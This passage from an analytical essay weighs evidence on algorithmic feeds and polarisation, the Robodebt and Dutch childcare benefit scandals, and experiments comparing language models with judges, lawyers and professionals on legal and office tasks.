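The evidence supports the second half much less. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a feed with the newest posts first. Over three months, that group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as Harari would expect. But they saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so the algorithms had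 apparently been showing people less of it than a chronological feed would. Their hostility to the other party, positions on issues and political knowledge did not measurably change.

Two companion experiments gave similar results. One removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Polarisation did not change, and the participants ended up knowing less about the news, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The other experiment, with 23,377 users, cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured eight attitudes, including belief in false claims, and could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. Meta's staff took part in this research, but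 the company had no right to block the results.

Null results like these could mislead, because the participants had already used the algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, as on Facebook, but turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of them came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

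The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users. The result matters for anyone who hopes to take a decision back from software, because switching the algorithm off was easy but its effects persisted in the lists of accounts people followed. However, neither switch changed how much users disliked the other party, and Harari's story is about dislike.

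Researchers can shift that dislike a little by altering the ranking themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. For a week, the extension moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts down for some users and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees in the first group and cooled by 2.5 in the second. While people were reading, anger and sadness fell in the first group and rose in the second, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion.

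They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, which is awkward for Harari. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a different browser-extension experiment, which suggests that toxic content does increase engagement. It therefore isn't settled whether the algorithms favored hatred itself or mostly political content.

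*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to compare several alternative rankings directly with one another on several platforms. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five replacements. The replacements favoured, for example, compassionate posts or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would like. On average, they narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, but did not change support for political violence. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, but time on X rose by 19 seconds, so X's own ranking was apparently not the best available at keeping people on the site.

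Stray and colleagues point out that 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years' worth of the rise in American partisan hostility, which has averaged 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. But that comparison also counts against Harari, because something else must have driven the rise for about half of that period, before anyone had a feed.

Harari's defenders have one good reply, which is that all of these experiments changed what some individuals saw while everybody else's feed stayed the same. If feeds have changed how politicians and journalists write, or who talks to whom, the control group is affected too, and the comparison can't detect the change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated giving everyone a chronological feed at once. This made the debate consistently less segregated, an effect that appears only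 at the level of the whole network, though the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

Current evidence supports Harari's claim that engagement-driven ranking can favour angry posts, but it falls well short of showing that this ranking is a major cause of social unrest, as he also claims. The feeds are better evidence of delegation. Companies gave software an editor's job because it kept people on the site, without waiting for proof that it had an editor's judgement.

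### Robodebt

Feeds decide what people see. The Australian government went further and let a formula decide what people owed.

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment shrinks as they earn more. Employers separately report each person's total earnings to the tax office, often for the whole financial year. From 2015 the government checked the fortnightly reports against the tax office's totals, in a debt-recovery programme that became known as Robodebt. Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, lists a pilot in early 2015 and several later versions under different names.

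When the two records disagreed, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or didn't explain the difference, the agency spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Where the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the agency raised a debt. Self-Employed Australia reproduces the passage of the official inquiry's report that describes this process.

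Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June. She correctly reports no income during the claim. Her employer's record, however, gives only her total for the financial year, A$13,000. Dividing that by 26 fortnights gives A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 during her claim. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the rules at the time), the agency appears to have overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, and she gets a demand for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

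The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that each person's income is steady all year. This did no harm to people whose income was steady. It did less harm when the employer had given the actual dates of the job, because the income was then averaged only over the fortnights the person had worked. It hurt people with irregular hours, of whom Australia has many, and people who moved between work and benefits within a year, whom benefits are meant to support.

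Deanna Amato's case was almost identical to the example above. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a student payment, but the agency averaged her wages over all twelve months. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that she later told the inquiry the mistake was "really obvious".

Counts of the victims differ because sources measure different things. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business, in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, reported A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people, some of whom never paid. The government that set up the inquiry referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal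 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Witnesses at the inquiry included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The scheme also cost more than it saved. Its planners expected A$4.7 billion in savings, but it delivered A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal* (2023).

Robodebt is a clear example of correlated error. If 1,000 caseworkers each decided 400 cases and ten of them wrongly used income averaging, 4,000 people would be at risk, and sooner or later a colleague who took over one of those files would ask where the figures came from. If one program used the same method for every case, all 400,000 people would be at risk. Weber counted consistency among the strengths of bureaucracy, but it also removes one of the ordinary ways of noticing a mistake, because no file looks odd beside the others.

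### Who knew about Robodebt, and how it ended

The error was not hard to find. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

People who appealed often won. The first tier of the administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme carried on, as Community Legal Centres Australia noted in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, but the formula was still applied to everyone else. The tribunal didn't routinely publish these rulings, so the next person to appeal was unlikely to know about them. Others paid without appealing because the letter looked official or because they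 no longer had payslips from years before.

People inside the government doubted the scheme's legality as well as its arithmetic. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission into it, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. She also found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal work had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out both findings. Unwelcome legal advice could conveniently be left as an unfinished draft, and one of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) is that departments must record their reasons when they leave advice in draft.

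Weber's Prussian officials quietly let their ruler's decree lapse, whereas the Australian officials, in Holmes's account, went to remarkable lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. No software deceived the Australian officials, and the formula had no interests of its own, but it gave them a steady supply of debts that nobody had to check individually.

Amato's case, which she took to the Federal Court in 2019, finally stopped the scheme. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and that November it ended the use of averaging. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

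Because one rule had produced the debts, the government could identify them as a class and cancel them together. If ten confused caseworkers had been responsible, somebody would have had to reopen their files one at a time. A correlated error is worse while it lasts but easier to undo, provided that the institution has kept records of which cases the rule touched. Still, more than four years passed between the pilot and the halt, and many people got their money back long after they had needed it.

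### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a program that learned from data, so its case is closer to modern AI. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for their costs afterwards. For years the administration made parents repay the entire year's benefit if they couldn't prove a small part of the costs, such as a few hundred euros of their own contribution. Some families were told to repay tens of thousands of euros.

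From 2013 the administration also used a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were given no information on why the model had selected a file.

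Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. It promised each of them at least €30,000.

Here too, people inside the agency knew of the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The courts were little help, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It blamed ministers, the tax administration, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021.

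The model helped to choose whom the officials checked, but people devised the rule that ruined families, and officials and judges enforced it. If officials had chosen files by lottery, the rule would still have ruined people, though the damage would have been spread more evenly between citizens and foreigners. The model added a bias that no single official had to take responsibility for, and this bias mattered so much because the consequences of a check were so severe.

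### Authority without skill

Neither system worked well. A junior clerk with Amato's payslips would have produced a more accurate result than the Robodebt formula within minutes. The harm required only the authority to demand money, too many cases for staff to examine each one, and appeals that corrected single decisions without changing the underlying rule. This solidly supports the danger claim and makes Harari's 2024 version, in which a narrow system does great damage inside a powerful structure, look more realistic than its critics tend to acknowledge.

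These cases do not support the claim that AI agents could outperform humans at bureaucracy. They also differ from Harari's example of an investor who follows the AI because its advice is better. The Australian government chose averaging to save money, because the formula was cheap to apply to hundreds of thousands of files, and not because it judged cases better than people did. If institutions often delegate for this reason, tests of how well AI performs will be a poor guide to where they use it.

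Better software might have prevented some of these failures. A capable language model that read Amato's file would very likely notice that she had stopped working in the middle of the year, and might refuse to call the result a debt. But officials carried on despite legal advice and tribunal rulings to much the same effect, so it isn't obvious that they would have listened to a program. A ministry that wants savings can also choose the instructions it gives the model. And the averaging rule was at least simple enough for an outsider to work out from a debt letter with a calculator. Whiteford would have had a harder time in 2017 if the figure had come from a model with no such rule.

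Both cases come from official inquiries, which are strong evidence of who knew what. Holmes's commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), so its account is better than any outside researcher could have produced. But governments hold inquiries into disasters, so the two cases don't show how often such systems fail. The Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines that Bovens and Zouridis studied also decided cases in bulk, and no royal commission has examined the millions of ordinary decisions that such systems get right. Neither inquiry compared its system with a similar office that used only human staff, and some of those offices have also been cruel and wrong.

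The two scandals show that simple software with official authority can do great harm for years in a rich democracy with working courts. They don't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to audit a random sample of automated programmes, including unremarkable ones. Holmes recommended that Australia consider a permanent body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and its records would be a much better basis for estimating the risk than a list of scandals.

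## Experiments comparing AI with lawyers and judges

Language models in a laboratory may have skill but have no authority, the reverse of Robodebt. Nobody has to obey a ruling that a model writes for a research paper, so researchers can test the capability claim by assessing only the quality of the work.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an allied army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. He argued on appeal that the prosecution also had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort. The judges had an hour to read the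 agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and decide the appeal.

Some judges read an earlier decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others read one that required it, which favoured overturning the conviction. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. They considered his character irrelevant to the legal question.

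The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's character had a large one, although no judge mentioned it in the written reasons. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Spamann and Klöhn later ran the same experiment on 91 students at elite American law schools for *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

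In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began the study. They ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that they report.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
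| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Opposes conviction | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Opposes conviction | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Like the students, GPT-4o changed its rulings with the precedent but not significantly with the defendant's character. Lawyers call a judge who decides this way a formalist. Legal realists think that judges also decide on moral and practical grounds, and often that they should. GPT-4o's written reasons always matched its rulings, whereas three of the judges gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling.

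But even when the precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time. These rulings weren't plainly wrong, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but the students gave it more weight than the model did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model had learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. The model also worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the judgment alone was about 164,000 words, more than it could read at once.

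The judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the law favored him as when it was against him. Neither formalism nor sympathy explains that, but only about eight judges saw each version, so much of the pattern may be due to chance.

Posner and Saran tried hard to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it. It still upheld his conviction after they told it to reason as a legal realist, adding moral arguments for the rule under which he was convicted. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 18 to 7 for conviction in three versions of the case and 17 to 8 in the fourth.

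Most of the newer models tested also ruled more like students than like judges. GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its results give some reason for caution because it tended to rule against the precedent at one randomness setting but followed it at a slightly higher one.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second case is much closer to a bureaucracy's routine work than the war crimes appeal is, because the judge only has to work out which of two rules applies.

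Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case in which a woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving. Damages for her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, but Kansas (at the time) capped such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law governs. Wyoming has a firm rule that its courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the people in it. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic.

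The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials in *Silicon Formalism*. It was correct in all 200 runs, and they found no invented sources or faulty logic in its opinions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, GPT-4o scored 90%, and the two weakest models scored 50%. GPT-4.1, one of those two, always applied the law of the friends' home state, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming.

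The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard had only one right answer. One judge gave respectable reasons for choosing Kansas law: the friends had rented the car there, the victim had received all her treatment there, and the two had no special relationship such as marriage. In the four Wyoming versions, the judges were right about 77% of the time on average. An error rate of about 23% on a clear rule is still high, particularly for people who apply rules for a living, but the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks.

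The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. The law required the Kansas cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Many apparently thought it unjust for a badly injured woman to lose two-thirds of her compensation because of where the car happened to crash. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it.

### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms can be more consistent than people. Human decision-makers suffer from bias, which pushes their decisions in one direction, and from noise, which scatters them, so that similar people get different results depending on who hears the case. An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same facts has no noise. It can also avoid some human biases, because it relies on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. Sunstein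 accepts that an algorithm can learn discrimination from its data, but thinks a properly built one could reduce discrimination.

His preferred evidence comes from bail decisions. New York judges are supposed to base these only on the risk that a defendant will flee. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model from the information the judges had, and found that following it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Researchers can observe whether released defendants flee, but nobody can observe whether Horvat deserved to win his appeal.

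*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who passed sentence in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper suggests that the models may therefore be more accurate. This conclusion seems premature because there is no right answer to measure accuracy against. A program that only printed the judges' average sentence would get a perfect score on this test, and if the judges were too harsh as a group, it would be too harsh every time.

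Posner, who teaches law at Chicago, and Saran think the students' results decisively contradict the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. Judges bend rules when the rules produce bad results, and on the realist view this keeps the law tolerable to the public. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

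This argument is weaker than it sounds. Students lack experience with witnesses, juries and lying lawyers, but the experiment didn't test any of that, so they could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so some of what looks like a humane response to remorse could be prejudice. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are its real ones, but the same doubt applies to the judges in this experiment, who never mentioned the defendant's character even though it seems to have swayed them.

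*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) gives better grounds for worry. It reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, that compared three models with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Such a model has no fixed balance between the two, so whoever writes its instructions decides how far rules should bend in every case at once. The choice moves from the people who handle individual cases to those who design the system, as it did when the Dutch agencies automated student grants, but the designers can now make it by writing a single sentence.

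Weaker models may not even be consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose work Posner and Saran cite, asked several models which side should win a series of hypothetical disputes, and some gave different answers to the identical question in up to half the cases. Models can be consistent when the rule is clear, as GPT-5 was when it answered the same version of the car accident case correctly every time. Sunstein's argument depends on models being consistent in hard cases too, which nobody has shown as convincingly.

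Strict application of the law protects people from officials who break it, but not from a bad law. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials bent the law, so a strict formalist would have stopped them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the judges themselves upheld the harsh reading of the benefits law, and a formalist machine might well have kept applying it after they changed their minds. Most bureaucratic decisions are more like the car accident case than the war crimes appeal, so for most of them GPT-5's record supports Harari's capability claim. In the remaining cases, the experiments can't show who judged better, because the disagreement is about what the law should do.

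### Lawyers' work

Lawyers spend more of their time reading, drafting and searching than arguing over principles, and these tasks are easier to grade. In the best trial so far, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with or without AI. The AI tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, a commercial product that searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds. AI raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%, and helped particularly with persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints. The students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of fabrications.

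In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz wrote that the question that matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform lawyers who don't. That is surely the right question for a law firm, but Harari claims that AI will do the work better than people, and a trial of people using AI can't test that. If anything, it shows that people and software were still useful to each other. However, Schwarcz's later research, which he discussed in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, found that stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI.

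How the tool presents its help also seems to matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial on debt collection cases in which the person sued never responded. A court can rule for the collector by default in such cases, but a person ought to check first that the papers justify it. Reviewers who had an AI tool that highlighted and cited the relevant passages worked faster and more accurately. In an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, AI highlighting cut the time spent on legal complaints by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference to time or quality.

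The main evidence on AI working alone comes from Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems. Its first legal report, in February 2025, compared four commercial products with lawyers on seven tasks from large law firms, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). An automated system graded the answers blind against model answers. The products were much faster, and the best of them beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at editing contracts, scoring 79.7%, and at researching the US securities regulator's database of company filings, scoring 70.1%. They tied with the leading product at 80.2% on putting events in chronological order, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*.

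The second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes 200 questions about American law, typical of those that come up in private practice. Three specialist products and ordinary ChatGPT all scored higher than the lawyers, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four scored within four points of each other. Since ChatGPT wasn't built for lawyers, this suggests that general models already supplied most of the skill. The products had more trouble with questions involving several jurisdictions.

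These results probably make AI look slightly too good compared with lawyers. The lawyers worked without generative AI, which fewer and fewer lawyers do, and vendors could withhold bad results, which would tend to make the remaining products look better. LexisNexis withdrew from most of the first study after the report had been written, and at least one major vendor took part in the second but didn't want its results made public, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes. On the other hand, every product in these tests used models that are now more than a year old.

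Tests on short tasks also make AI look better than tests on whole cases would. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (November 2026) reviews the public benchmarks and concludes that models do well on individual legal tasks but do not yet complete demanding multi-step work reliably. It also cites evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. The cases may be as much the reason as the drafting, because cheap drafting lets people file claims that no lawyer would have taken on.

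### Finding loopholes

Some people fear that an AI that knows every rule will also find every gap between the rules. Tax law is the obvious place to look, since a gap there is worth money. In *Shelter Check* (2022), the tax scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed an AI system that would search the law for gaps that allow tax avoidance, so that the government could close them before taxpayers found them. The same system would be just as useful to a firm that sells tax shelters.

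Experiments have mostly measured how well AI reads tax rules, which is easier than finding loopholes in them. Nay and colleagues (2024), whom Posner and Saran cite, gave models multiple-choice questions, and the best model scored roughly 70% on the US tax code and 90% on Treasury regulations. To find a loophole, a model has to combine provisions in a new way and show that the combination works. A good experiment would give a model an old version of a tax code and see whether it finds a gap that lawmakers have since closed, although the model may well have read about that loophole in training. Using newly drafted bills would avoid that problem, but tax lawyers would have to check each supposed loophole.

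The judging experiments are relevant to schemes that satisfy the letter of a statute, though their designers probably didn't intend this. Courts have long refused to honour some of these schemes. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court disregarded a corporate reorganisation that met the literal terms of the tax law, because its only purpose was to avoid tax. An AI adviser that considers only a statute's wording will propose such schemes, and an AI judge that does the same could approve them. The judge might still reject them, because the courts' refusal is now itself a legal doctrine that a model can apply like any other. But applying the doctrine requires assessing a transaction's real purpose, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested were bad at balancing a rule against anything outside it.

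Governments would have one advantage in such a contest, since they can amend the law once they know of a gap. But they are slow, and a loophole that spreads through AI advice could cause large losses before a parliament votes to close it.

### Remembering the law and inventing it

Harari's claim that AI can "remember all laws" confuses being trained on laws with being able to recall them. A model trained on every published statute can still fail to recall a particular one, and may make something up instead.

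Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked early models specific questions about American court cases and found that they fabricated answers between 58% and 88% of the time, a range that Posner and Saran quote. Those models are now very old. Tools that look up sources before answering did better but were still unreliable. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest legal publishers, and found that each gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Many of these errors were subtler than an invented case. A tool might cite a real judgment for something the judgment doesn't hold, which a busy reader is less likely to catch.

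GPT-5, by contrast, invented nothing in the car accident case, probably because it had every relevant statute and precedent in front of it and had little need to rely on memory. An office that gives an AI the whole file and the governing rules is therefore in a much better position than a litigant who asks a chatbot what the law is, though somebody still has to know which rules apply.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this rate on general factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4%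 for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages apply only to the questions a model doesn't know the answer to. Suppose one model knows the answers to 800 questions out of 1,000 and guesses on 59% of the rest. It produces 118 false statements. Another knows only 600 but guesses on 11% of the rest, and produces 44. A court should probably prefer the second model. When a clerk says "I don't know", someone looks up the answer, but a confident false answer may go straight into a ruling. The questions weren't about law, so the figures don't predict error rates in legal work, but they do show that language models don't have to guess at a high rate. Buyers can choose a model that guesses less, though one that often declines to answer may look worse in a sales demonstration.

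### Clients, disputed facts, negotiation and responsibility

Both judging experiments began with settled facts. In the war crimes appeal the two sides had agreed on them, and in the accident case an earlier judge had written the findings. Much of a trial judge's work comes before the facts are settled, when witnesses contradict each other and the judge has to decide whom to believe. A model that reads a transcript may lack things a judge can use, such as the chance to interrupt with a question.

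Lawyers also have to gather the facts of a case. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, representing defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviewees saw the most promise in AI that searches large volumes of digital evidence, less in AI that deals with clients, and the least in AI for courtroom work and defence strategy. A real client may be frightened, ashamed or lying, and may not know which details matter, whereas a benchmark presents the client's problem in a clear paragraph. The interviewees' views are the opinions of a small group, not measurements, but no Vals score contradicts them.

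Most legal disputes end without a published judgment, many of them in a settlement. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) asserts that negotiation, advocacy and client counselling are beyond AI because they require interpersonal skills that it can't replicate. That assertion may not hold for long, since a language model can exchange offers and patiently explain a risk at any hour. The comparisons with lawyers have not tested whether it gets a better deal for the client than a lawyer would.

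Better performance doesn't make an AI responsible for its decisions. Courts have punished lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, and the threat of punishment gives other lawyers a reason to check, but a model has no licence to lose. Posner said in his lecture that when a case could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin". A human would be no more accurate than a machine in such a case, but the losing party can name the person who decided it, appeal against the decision, and in many American states vote against the judge at the next election.

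## Tests of AI agents on office work

In the legal experiments, a model received a complete set of papers and wrote one answer, which is rarely how officials work. A caseworker finds the right file, notices that a form is missing, looks up a rule in an internal manual, updates a database and moves on to the next applicant, perhaps hundreds of times a month. Since 2024, researchers have built tests that give AI agents such work. Some measure how much of it agents can finish. Others measure whether agents get the same task right every time, or whether they follow a rule that prevents them from delivering the result someone asked for.

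### How much agents can finish

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier tests, placed agents in a simulated software firm with its own document store, task tracker and chat system, where language models played the colleagues. The researchers wrote 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and finance, drawing on a US government database of occupations, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models. Each task had several checkpoints. Short programs checked most of them, and a language model graded those that needed judgement, such as whether the agent had cleared up an ambiguous question with the right finance director. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed every checkpoint in 30.3% of the tasks. That model dates from 2025, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

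*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered many more kinds of work. The OpenAI team started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within them, it picked the 44 occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document a professional produced in response. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

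For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared two unlabeled documents, one by a model and one by the professional, and chose the better one. A single comparison took over an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in autumn 2025, with work rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the ratings depended a good deal on who was judging. They may also sometimes have known which document came from a model, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

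The score rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the best GDPval result in February 2026 at 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. More recent scores are harder to interpret because they come from a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which a language model picks the winner. Models compete only with each other in this version, so the scores don't show how they compare with human professionals. On its second edition, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1853 and its Opus 5 has 1824, according to the software vendor Vellum. If these ratings follow the usual scale, Fable 5.1 would win about 54% of its contests with Opus 5.

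The third test uses work that clients paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past projects from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agree with each other much more often than GDPval's experts do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement.

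The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of its Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the researchers also improved the setup. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the money ran out. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best agents can probably complete more than 15.8% now.

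### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham's comparison is useful because it covers three tests at the same point in time. These are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

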